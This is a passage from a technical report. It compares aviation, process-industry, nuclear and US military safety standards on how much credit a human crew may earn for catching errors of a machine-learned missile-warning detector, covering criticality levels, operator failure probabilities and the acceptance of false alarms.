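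By this comparison, the wording of a missile-warning detector's message matters. A message that gives the position of a possible missile resembles a traffic advisory, while one that reports an attack under way and triggers a fixed procedure is closer to a resolution advisory. The crew makes the final decision in both cases, but the second message leaves it less to decide. The reason that seems to favour a lower level for terrain warnings doesn't apply here, because a wrong response to a false attack report could be catastrophic.

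### Silent failure as a failure in its own right

Paragraph 5.4.2 of the FAA's circular on system design gives a more general rule for indications that tell a crew about faults in the airplane's own systems. The FAA treats the loss of such an indication as a failure condition in itself, because it reduces the crew's ability to cope with the underlying fault. Designers must class the condition as major unless they can show otherwise. They must also assess unwanted operation, including nuisance alerts, and use current technology to detect as many genuine faults as possible with as few false indications as possible. The FAA does not specify how many false indications are acceptable to avoid missing one genuine fault.

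The rule doesn't strictly cover terrain, traffic or missiles, which are outside the system, but its logic still applies to them. A crew that expects a warning behaves differently from one that doesn't, so the absence of a warning can mislead it. Under this rule, a designer who wants a rating below major has to justify it, and the fact that the function only informs people is not sufficient by itself.

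A warning system that has failed silently has what engineers call a latent failure, one that stays hidden until somebody checks for it or needs the function. If such a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, designers must eliminate it where practical and otherwise limit how long it can stay hidden. One method that the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000:

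failure rate per flight hour × hours between checks ≤ 1/1000

A monitor that fails silently once in 100,000 flight hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. If a second failure after the hidden one would be catastrophic, the second must occur no more than about once in a million flight hours to keep the combined probability at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This arithmetic works for a component that breaks during service in a way that a check can detect. A learned detector can instead have a blind spot from its first day of service, such as a type of launch missing from its training data. It can still pass every self-test that uses familiar examples, so running those tests more often would not shorten the exposure. Designers would need new test data that happened to expose the weakness, or an independent sensor that didn't share it.

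### An assistance role does not set the level

The TCAS II specification sets out the system's core logic in pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language, because coordination between aircraft depends on every manufacturer using the same logic. A standard set of tests exercises every column of the tables that govern the system's behaviour. A learned function has no such tables, so regulators are developing separate methods for judging its training and performance.

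EASA sorts AI applications into three levels according to the human's role, separate from the software levels A to E. Level 1 covers assistance to people, Level 2 covers cooperation between people and AI, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. EASA (2026) included Level 3 in a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. A missile-warning detector that only informs its crew would probably be Level 1.

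Classifying software as AI Level 1 does not reduce the assurance required. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain that EASA's AI levels help to decide which guidance applies, while the usual safety assessment still sets the assurance level. EASA at first intended to accept only applications that had no learned components at Level A or B, and whose learned components developers had trained in advance on labelled examples. It also does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because the component is part of a larger system.

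The pilot's role can still lower the level indirectly, through the safety assessment. For example, Collins replaced an algorithm with a small neural network that needs much less computation to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. It chose this function as a low-risk trial with the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the function received Level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop.

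The pilot's role can't be the whole reason for the low level, because the pilot also decides how to respond to terrain and collision warnings. A poor cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, the crew has time to think about it, and a controller normally has to approve the change. The low level seems to depend as much on these mild consequences as on the pilot. Even at Level D, Collins had to document the network's operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The network was only one component of the software, but the FAA gave no further relief for that.

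### Rules still in draft

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its framework for learned functions. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among their main subjects. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace), will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

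SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee's 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

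The first issue of the civil standard for machine-learning systems will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is above Level C. A learned detector rated at Level B would therefore fall outside the standard, so its developers couldn't simply adopt the method for a military warning centre.

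The FAA has concentrated on individual projects, settling new questions with each applicant in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, not a set of certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap recommends starting with narrow, less critical functions, such as advisory functions at Level D, and distinguishes between models that have finished learning and models that continue to learn in service.

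The FAA also worries that the joint standard emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. The agency expects applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For a warning detector, these measurements would give a crew more information than a certificate of good development practice, but they would not show how often the crew catches the detector's errors.

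### Little yet on overreliance

The newer material on AI adds little to the FAA's general caution about overreliance on crews. None of the seven principles that Bezzecchi and colleagues list from the FAA roadmap explicitly addresses overreliance. One is to avoid treating AI like a person and to keep responsibility with the designers. This may discourage misplaced trust, but it doesn't specify how much reliance a designer should expect.

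EASA's concept papers rely mainly on explainability. A pilot should receive understandable and relevant information about how the AI produced its result, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This could help a crew reject a bad result if the explanation reveals the problem. But a plausible explanation of a wrong result could lead the crew to accept it, so a designer would need to test the explanations with crews.

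Europe's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, Article 14, requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a system to remain aware of automation bias, particularly for systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. That description fits advisory warnings well. But the article sets no maximum rate at which people may accept wrong advice.

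The first issue of the joint industry standard does not cover human factors. EUROCAE lists a separate report on human factors concerns for safety-related AI, also a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. To use the standard, a developer needs a hazard assessment that assigns Level C or below, and an easy way to get one is to assume that the crew will catch the detector's errors. The standard then covers the detector's training in detail but does not address the human behaviour that justified the level.

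### A learned traffic detector

PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean, is one of the machine-learned warning functions that have come closest to certification. It scans the sky for other aircraft and alerts the pilot. It is meant to back up existing traffic systems and, unlike TCAS, doesn't need a transponder signal. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association gives the example of a glider without electronic tracking that descends towards the airplane's path. PilotEye is meant to detect the glider early enough for the pilot to think and turn away calmly.

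Daedalean aimed for Level C for PilotEye, which only points out traffic. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported in June that regulators had completed two of four audits of PilotEye and its helicopter version, and that certification was expected by the end of 2025. AOPA reported in October that the FAA and EASA were still certifying PilotEye. The company had earlier planned certification for 2023, so even this advisory function was years behind schedule.

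PilotEye and TCAS II both warn of collisions, but PilotEye's target is one level lower, probably because it shows the pilot where to look and does not command a manoeuvre. In the same early plan, Daedalean also aimed for Level C for visual landing guidance that assists a pilot, and one level higher, Level B, once the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing.

Level C for the traffic detector is a developer's target, not a regulator's ruling, and the credit given for having a pilot depends on what the pilot can check. Aerospace Testing International reported that the aerospace company Destinus had completed its purchase of Daedalean and planned to speed up defence uses of its AI, including seekers for interceptors and cruise missiles. A seeker has no pilot to confirm what it detects. A missile-warning crew can check a report, but not by looking out of a window, and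 radar takes minutes to confirm a satellite report. Level C for a traffic detector is therefore weak support for Level C in a warning centre.

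## How much risk reduction do industrial and nuclear power standards allow an operator?

Unlike aviation regulators, regulators in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, put a number on how often an operator fails to deal with a fault. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for those industries, lets a plant treat an operator who responds to an alarm as part of a safety function and claim a specific reduction in risk for that response.

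HSE usually assumes that an operator fails once in ten demands, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and so reduces the risk by a factor of 10. The lowest PFD it allows is 0.01, which means the operator reduces the risk by a factor of 100. A plant can claim this only if it has taken exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

HSE presents these figures as assumptions and cites no experiments for them. Its guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, doesn't cover what reliability a plant should assign to an operator. It warns that formal methods of estimating human error need expert users and are open to user error. The one-in-ten figure is therefore best read as a cautious convention.

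### The operator's factor of ten

Plants usually have several layers of protection, and the operator is one of them. Kosmowski (2015), in *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety*, describes a common method that multiplies the frequency of a fault by the PFD of each layer in turn. Suppose that a fault occurs once in ten years. The ordinary control system fails to contain it one time in ten, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown system fails one time in a hundred:

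0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year

The accident then happens about once in 100,000 years. The operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten, and if the operator fails, the shutdown system still has a 99% chance of stopping the accident. A missile-warning crew has no automatic system to back it up. The next layer is a group of commanders who get much of their information from the same crew, and Kosmowski notes that the layers' risk reductions can simply be multiplied only if the layers are independent.

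HSE sorts safety alarms into two classes according to how much risk reduction the plant claims for them.

| | Low-integrity safety alarm | Safety instrumented alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction claimed | Up to a factor of 10 | More than a factor of 10 |
| PFD of the whole function | 0.1 or more | Below 0.1 |
| SIL required | None | SIL 1 or 2 |
| Equipment | May share the ordinary control system | Separate, unless the control system is also safety-related |

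The dividing line is a risk reduction factor of 10 because safety integrity level (SIL) 1 starts just below a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. A plant that claims a larger factor is claiming SIL-rated performance, so it must build and maintain the alarm as a SIL-rated system. The claim covers the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or switch that the operator uses.

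Every link in that chain has to work, so the failure probabilities roughly add. If the equipment fails on 1 demand in 100 and the operator also fails on 1 in 100, the function fails on about 1 in 50, which is SIL 1. Even with perfect equipment, an operator at HSE's best figure of 0.01 would leave the function just outside the SIL 2 band. HSE nevertheless mentions SIL 2 as a possible level for an alarm system including its operator, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Kosmowski is stricter and advises against claiming a PFD below 0.01 for any operator action, even a simple one with several alarms.

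By this estimate, a detector and a crew that must act on its reports could together reach SIL 1 but not SIL 4. A better detector would not change that, because most of the failures would still be the crew's.

### What must a plant do to earn the credit?

HSE lists conditions for safety-related alarms from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users:

- The alarm system is independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless those are also safety-related.
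- The operator has a clear written procedure for each alarm, with a response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and has trained in it.
- The alarm is easy to distinguish from others, has the highest priority and stays on view for as long as it is active.
- The plant states the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verifies both.

The alarm must also leave enough time. *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) explains that under the alarm management standard IEC 62682, an alarm is valid only if the operator has a defined response and can complete it in time. Kosmowski puts the shortest workable time at three to five minutes, depending on the hazard. A warning crew may have about that long to judge a report of an attack, which is much harder than closing a valve.

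Kemble summarises further requirements for alarms that protect human life. Plants must test these alarms periodically and record the results, and operators must have formal training before taking responsibility for them. If an alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the plant needs a substitute alarm or procedure unless the danger is absent. These duties continue as long as the plant relies on the alarm, so the credit can lapse even if nobody has changed the equipment.

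False alarms also reduce the credit allowed for an operator. Kosmowski warns that spurious alarms, or many alarms at once, can greatly increase the chance of operator error. HSE tells plants to track nuisance alarms, response times and workload for the same reason. A missile-warning detector that often raised false alarms might therefore make its crew slower to believe a true one, and a test of the detector alone would not reveal this.

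Operators can also rely too much on the absence of an alarm. Kemble considers whether plants should add an alarm that sounds when a shutdown valve fails to close. The alarm would reveal a hidden failure, but operators might take its silence as proof that the plant was safe instead of checking.

### Displays for actions that have no automatic backup

Nuclear plants automate the first response to an accident. *Instruments monitoring radiation and process variables during accidents*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that operators cannot always tell at the start what kind of accident they have, so they cannot always know the right response. Designers therefore make the reactor shut down and the emergency cooling start automatically. Operators act mostly later, and they need reliable instruments to do so.

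IEEE 497, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers these instruments. It sorts the quantities they measure into types by how operators use them. Type A variables provide the main information for planned manual actions that safety systems need in an accident and that no automatic control performs. An example would be a water level that operators use to decide when to switch a pump to another tank, in a plant where the switch is not automatic. Types B to F cover things such as the state of the safety functions, the release of radiation and damage to the fuel.

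The NRC's 1983 guidance put Type A displays in its most demanding category, which required redundant channels, backup power and proof that the equipment would survive an accident. Since its 2002 edition, IEEE 497 has set requirements by type of variable. The international version, IEC's *Criteria for accident monitoring instrumentation for nuclear power generating stations* (2017), has separate selection and qualification criteria for each of the six types.

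Outside the United States, many nuclear engineers use IEC 61226, which grades functions rather than displays. Category A is for functions with the main role in preventing or limiting an accident, category B is for functions that support those in A, and category C is for functions with an indirect role. Developers follow IEC 60880 for category A software and IEC 62138, which requires less rigorous development, for B and C.

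Type A in IEEE 497 and category A in IEC 61226 are separate labels. IEEE 497 refers to no scheme for grading functions, which the experts who reviewed it for international use saw as a major obstacle. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2017) therefore suggests possible mappings from the variable types to the functions in a draft of IEC 61226. The two standards still agree on the main point, since the 2009 edition of IEC 61226 included in category A the information and controls that operators need for specified manual actions to bring the plant to a safe, stable state.

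Here, relying on a person raises the equipment's level, whereas in aviation it usually lowers it. The two practices are consistent because they apply to different equipment. Counting on pilots to correct a flight-control system's faults can lower that system's level, but it makes the display that reveals those faults more important.

A missile-warning detector is closer to the display than to the flight-control system. Its crew has to make a judgement that no machine will make for them, and the detector supplies some of the main information they use. By the nuclear reasoning, leaving the decision to people is an argument for a higher criticality level. The argument is strongest for a detector that merges all the data before the crew sees them.

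Nuclear designers can avoid the problem by automating the action. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a modern Westinghouse reactor, identifies no specific planned manual actions of the Type A kind. Designers of an attack-warning system cannot do this if people are to stay in charge of the decision.

The NRC's 1983 guidance also covered cases where one of two redundant displays fails and the operators can't tell which is right. If the confusion could lead them to defeat a safety function or fail to carry it out, the plant had to give them further information, such as a third channel or a different measurement with a known relation to the first. A warning crew whose detector reports missiles while the radar shows none has much the same problem. A second copy of the detector would not help, since it would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

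### When can operators back up failed digital controls?

The NRC's rules on manual action come closest to addressing how far a crew can make up for faulty software. A reactor's safety system typically has several redundant channels, so that one broken part does not disable it. But if every channel runs the same program, one hidden defect can make them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), also known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, tells the agency's reviewers how to judge a plant's defences against such failures.

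A plant can try to rule out such defects by testing, but the NRC accepts this only for very simple designs. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. Tests of a learned detector could not come close to this coverage, because even a 10-by-10-pixel image, with each pixel either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions.

If the failure matters enough and the plant can't show that other measures are adequate, it must provide a different means of protection that the same defect is unlikely to disable. A manual action can serve as this backup if it meets four criteria:

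- A human factors evaluation has shown that operators can perform it, and can do so reliably.
- The supporting equipment is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.
- Operators can reach that equipment during the accident, and it is good enough to work under those conditions.
- The displays and controls can keep the plant within its operating limits.

For the most important safety functions, the NRC also expects the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and different from it. The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that a defect in that system could affect, so that a faulty computer can't block the operator's command. A plant may propose an equally safe alternative.

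The second criterion would determine whether a missile-warning crew could count as a backup to the detector. The crew could not count if all its information came through the detector, even if a display showed the same result in another format or the detector generated an explanation of its own output.

Meeting the criteria can lower the system's importance in the NRC's scheme. One reason to rate a safety system as highly significant is that its failure could lead directly to an unacceptable accident that no other automatic system or validated manual action would prevent. A validated manual action removes that reason, although the system may still get the high rating on other grounds. The NRC therefore gives credit for human mitigation only after the plant has produced evidence for it.

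The NRC also grades human actions by risk. Under its guidance on changes to operator actions, it gives high-risk actions a detailed human factors review, medium-risk actions a less detailed one, and low-risk actions little or none. Each action thus has something like its own criticality level. A warning centre could grade the task of rejecting a false alarm in the same way, which would be more informative than recording only that a human is in the loop.

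### Time available and time required

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of the agency's review plan, describes a four-phase method for validating a manual action.

In the first phase, analysts compare the time available to the operators with the time they need. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The time needed is the total time for the operators' steps, such as acknowledging the alarm, diagnosing the problem, finding the procedure and starting a pump. The analysts may count only on alarms and displays that would still work during the event. They must also leave a margin for uncertainty, and one acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible mistake.

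Suppose the plant allows 40 minutes for an action that takes 15, and recovery from the worst single mistake takes another 10. The crew needs at most 25 minutes, so the action passes. But the margin, which is the 40 minutes available minus the 15 the action takes, is only 25 minutes. The NRC looks more closely at complex situations and at actions with limited margin, such as less than 30 minutes.

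The second phase is a preliminary check, which the NRC recommends for new designs and complex changes. People who did not do the original analysis confirm the estimates with walkthroughs, mock-ups or a partial simulator. Where the margin is short, they should use at least two methods, because estimates from expert judgement can be biased.

The third phase tests real crews in a full simulator in real time. At an operating plant, every crew takes part. The average crew must be at least as fast as the analysts estimated, and each crew must finish within the time available with the margin included. When the action is a backup to digital protection, the scenarios must cover a range of software failures and failed displays. These requirements are much more thorough than Boeing's test of the MCAS assumption, which left out the false sensor reading.

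The last phase continues for as long as the plant relies on the action. The plant has to monitor whether operators keep the skill and whether changes in equipment, procedures or training have undermined it. The NRC says the plant should consider automating the action if crews can't perform it reliably.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so every action by a warning crew would have a margin of less than 30 minutes. The NRC doesn't forbid such actions, but it would want stronger evidence for them. If an action fails the test, the NRC's remedy is to automate it. That is the wrong remedy for nuclear weapons, because automation would remove the human judgement that the credit is for. The remaining options are to give the crew better information, give it more time or claim less credit.

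The NRC also notes in the same chapter that operators can become inattentive when they have too little work and respond late when they have too much. Warning crews probably face both problems, since a real or false alarm could interrupt a long, quiet shift with a few minutes of intense work.

### What happens to the credit when the alarm fails?

The NRC has a rule for failures that mislead operators or deprive them of information without disabling any automatic protection. Its example is a common-cause failure in digital annunciators, the panels that show alarms in a control room. Analysts may assume that operators then fail to take the required action with a probability of 1, or calculate a new probability if they can justify it, for instance because other instruments would still reveal the problem.

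Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 years and damages the reactor core unless the operators act. With working alarms, the operators fail one time in a hundred. The NRC treats a common-cause failure as not significant for risk if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 10⁻⁷ per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The table covers only core damage.

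| Condition of the alarms | Operator failure | Core damage per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | None |
| Failed, but other instruments help | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failed, with no other help | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even if other instruments let the operators succeed 90% of the time, the increase is nine times the limit. To stay under the limit, the operators would have to fail less than 2% of the time without their alarms.

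Under the rule, a plant cannot assume that its operators will perform as well without their alarms as with them. It must estimate their performance again for the conditions that the failure creates. Similarly, an engineer who wanted credit for a missile-warning crew would have to estimate how the crew performs when the detector is wrong, rather than use its ordinary performance with a detector that is nearly always right.

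All these documents are guidance for reviewers, and plants may propose other methods. The guidance may change soon. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. In December 2025 the agency also proposed adopting a newer standard for the power, instruments and controls of reactor safety systems.

### Britain's approach and the arrival of AI

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic protection against fast faults, typically those that need a response within 30 minutes. People can have a role in responding to slower faults if the company running the plant shows that they will have enough time and information. By that standard, almost any missile attack would be too fast for a safety case that relied on people.

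British law sets no fixed factor for human reliability, but it requires plants to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that this test doesn't require a plant to quantify the risk, although plants normally also compare their calculated risk with ONR's numerical targets. A plant can therefore include an operator who follows good practice in its argument, but it would still have to show that no reasonable improvement was missing.

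Mascherona and colleagues, engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, apply this approach to AI that shares control of a reactor. They regard the handover of control between the AI and the operator as the main hazard. Its possible causes include gaps in the AI's training data, poor operator training, and too much or too little trust in the automation. They analyse handovers only where a machine has some control, which excludes decision support, where the human remains the main decision-maker. That makes sense for handovers, but most of the same causes could affect advice, and crew members with full control of a decision can still follow the machine's advice without judging it for themselves.

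*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) deals with AI advice more directly. Bye works for the Halden project, a long-running international research programme in Norway on nuclear control rooms. He argues that safety requirements should stay the same whatever technology a system uses. An AI that answers correctly 94% of the time may be good enough for some uses, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

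Bye also thinks analysts can still use existing methods of human reliability analysis when operators work with AI, provided the method starts from the person's role. He suggests that AI may not introduce failure modes that ordinary automation lacks, because people's relation to the technology matters more than how it works inside. He is less sure about a basic assumption in those methods, that people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring. He asks whether a generation that has never done the work by hand will be able to review it.

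Engineers often use "trust" to mean that a system performs well, but Bye prefers to call that trustworthiness. An operator can trust a system that is wrong or distrust one that is always right. A high test score for a missile-warning detector is evidence that it is trustworthy, but does not show that the crew will trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Human mitigation credit for false alarms depends on the crew doubting them.

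Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI could give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. This would also measure how often they reject the bad advice. It would be reckless in a live warning centre, given that a training tape caused a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1979, but it might work in a simulator. His paper sets out research questions and has no figures on how often operators catch an AI's mistakes.

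### Acting on a true alarm and rejecting a false one

HSE's figures cover an operator's failure to act on a true alarm. That is the right measure for a plant, where an unnecessary shutdown is usually safe and the main danger is that a tank overflows because nobody closed the valve.

For a false report of a missile attack, the crew's task is to withhold a response. The relevant figure is the chance that the crew accepts the report even though no attack is under way. These are two different conditional probabilities, and neither can be calculated from the other:

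- P(crew does not act, given that the alarm is true)
- P(crew accepts the alarm, given that it is false)

Four imaginary crews show how far apart they can be.

| Crew | Fails to act on a true alarm | Accepts a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every alarm | 0% | 100% |
| Believes no alarm | 100% | 0% |
| Believes nine alarms in ten, at random | 10% | 90% |
| Judges correctly nine times in ten | 10% | 10% |

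The last two crews both match HSE's typical figure of 0.1 for true alarms, but one lets through nine times as many false alarms as the other. The first crew would look perfect by the industrial measure but would deserve no credit for catching false alarms.

Some of the conditions that earn credit in a plant could make the second figure worse. Responding to every alarm in the same simple way helps prevent hesitation, but it gives the operator no chance to decide that an alarm is false. Drills in which every alarm is real have the same drawback. Other conditions, especially independent equipment and a manageable workload, help with both responding to real alarms and recognizing false ones.

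The industrial figure could also be too pessimistic. It includes operators who don't notice the alarm, freeze, or turn the wrong valve, errors that would not make a crew believe in an attack that isn't happening. A crew with a clear radar picture and enough time might reject far more than nine false alarms in ten. The plant data can't show whether it would, which is a reason not to use the figure in either direction.

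HSE's guidance on operator response excludes tasks in which the operator's own failure would start a major accident. A crew that wrongly confirmed an attack could start one, so its error belongs at the beginning of the accident sequence rather than among the layers of protection.

The NRC's treatment of spurious operation, in which a safety system acts without cause, is a closer match. Operators may have to recognise that the action was unnecessary and undo its effects, and the NRC lets plants take credit for this under the same four criteria. The agency warns that a partial action combined with a false display of success can take longer to diagnose than a complete failure. But it also says that spurious operation is normally evident, because instruments on the pump or valve show that it has moved. A false report from a missile-warning detector moves no equipment, so it produces no such indication.

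The NRC's method would therefore suit missile warning better than HSE's number. Engineers could give real crews false sensor data and an independent radar picture, then measure how many false reports they accept before time runs out. The tests would also have to include scenarios in which the attack is real, because otherwise a crew could score perfectly by rejecting every report.

Crews would need to reject 44 false reports of an attack in a row to show with 99% confidence that they accept fewer than one in ten. To show that they accept fewer than one in a hundred, they would need to reject about 460 in a row. Divided among ten crews, that is 46 false reports each, and the crews would learn to expect them long before the test ended.

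## How does the US military standard rate software that informs a decision?

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard, has separate categories for software that only informs people. Engineers grade each software function by the harm its failure could cause and by how much control the software has over events. The result is a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

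The scheme comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with a change notice dated 27 September 2023. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) links that change to the Defense Department's plan for reducing civilian harm. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E, rather than a successor, in a safety supplement issued on 1 May. The definitions and tables below follow the 2012 text.

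### Severity and control

Military engineers rate most hazards by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense does not consider this enough for software, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate how likely a single software function is to fail. For software, they instead combine severity with a control category.

The standard sorts mishaps into four categories of severity. A mishap is in the highest category, catastrophic, if it could kill at least one person or cost at least $10 million, among other criteria. A fatal forklift accident and a mistaken nuclear launch therefore get the same severity rating.

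A launch ordered in reply to a false alarm can be considered a mishap. The 2012 definition covers "unintentional" death, and although the launch would be deliberate, nobody would have intended to attack a country that had not attacked first. The main guide to applying the standard, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), defines a mishap more broadly, as an unplanned event that results in death or other harm. A missed detection is harder to classify as a mishap, since an enemy would intend the deaths. The ratings below treat both errors as catastrophic.

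The control categories run from most to least control:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or it displays information that calls for immediate action.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Either way, there are independent safeguards.
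4. **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything relevant to safety nor provides information about it.

Engineers then read the index from a matrix.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
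| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
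| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

A programme can leave the work undone, but its manager must then record the risk in the last column and decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

### Three descriptions of software that informs

A missile-warning detector that only advises a crew could plausibly belong in category 2, 3 or 4. The definitions differ in the kind of information the software provides, what the operator does with it and what else protects against a mistake.

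| | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "Safety-significant" | "Of a safety-critical nature" | "Of a safety-related nature" |
| Operator's task | Take an immediate, predetermined action | Make critical decisions | Make decisions, with no action needed to avoid a mishap |
| Safeguards | Not enough: a software fault or delay allows the mishap or fails to prevent it | Several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, its detection and its display | None specified |
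| Index if catastrophic | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The department uses "safety-related" only for marginal and negligible severity, and "safety-critical" for catastrophic and critical severity. Information about a possible nuclear attack is therefore safety-critical, which rules out category 4, even though that category seems the natural one for advice. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, also conclude that category 3 is the lowest available for software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. The matrix nevertheless has an entry for category 4 with catastrophic severity, and a developer who wanted less work could cite that entry.

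The other half of the category 4 definition, "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap", is less helpful because the same software could satisfy it for one error and not for another. If a detector reports an attack that isn't happening, the crew can avoid a mistaken launch by doing nothing, so a false alarm arguably fits the phrase. If the detector misses a real attack, somebody has to act, so a missed attack does not fit.

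The definitions of categories 2 and 3 also don't quite fit software that informs a critical decision but does not call for a predetermined action and has no independent safeguards behind it. A missile-warning detector could easily be such software. Category 2 is the cautious choice, because a fault could still allow the mishap.

### Three ways to build the detector

Suppose first that a learned filter screens the satellite detections and shows the crew only the events it classifies as worth attention. If it discards a real launch, the crew has nothing to check, so the filter is more than a clerical aid, though it may look like one. No category describes a filter exactly, but the closest is category 2, where a software failure "will allow, or fail to prevent, mishap occurrence". An engineer could also argue for category 1, since nobody can intervene over an event they never see, although that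 category is about controlling hardware. Both categories give an index of 1 here.

The filter could move to category 3 if the crew learned of the discarded events from several independent sources, such as ground radars and an unfiltered feed from other satellites. A second screen showing the filter's output would not count, because the safeguards in category 3 must cover detection as well as display.

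In another design, the detector shows a confidence score beside the raw sensor data. The crew can use the data to disagree with the score, and no procedure prescribes a response to a given score. This design is the best candidate for category 3 and index 2, but only if its safeguards are redundant and independent. The raw data are independent of the detector's calculations but not of the sensor, so a glint of sunlight that causes a false detection may also look like a rocket to the crew. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) interprets "several" mechanisms as at least three. The raw data and one radar network would count as two at most.

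The last design merges all the sensor data and displays a verdict that an attack is under way, which the crew has little time to check. If the procedure requires the crew to alert senior commanders at once, the verdict calls for an immediate, predetermined action, as in category 2. The definition of category 2 also assumes that the operator has only enough time for an adequate response. The developer could argue that the crew can reject the verdict and is therefore making a critical decision, as in category 3. But the detector has already used the sensors that might have served as independent safeguards.

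| Design | Deciding phrase | Category | Index | What would change the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | "Will allow, or fail to prevent" | 2, arguably 1 | 1 | Falls to 2 if independent sources show the crew what the filter discards |
| Score beside raw data | "Redundant, independent" | 3 | 2 | Rises to 1 if the safeguards don't qualify and engineers choose category 2 |
| Merged verdict | "Immediate" and "predetermined action" | 2 | 1 | Falls to 2 if the crew also gets separate sensor pictures and time to compare them |

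People make the final decision in all three designs, so that fact alone does not determine the index.

### How do the joint services settle doubtful cases?

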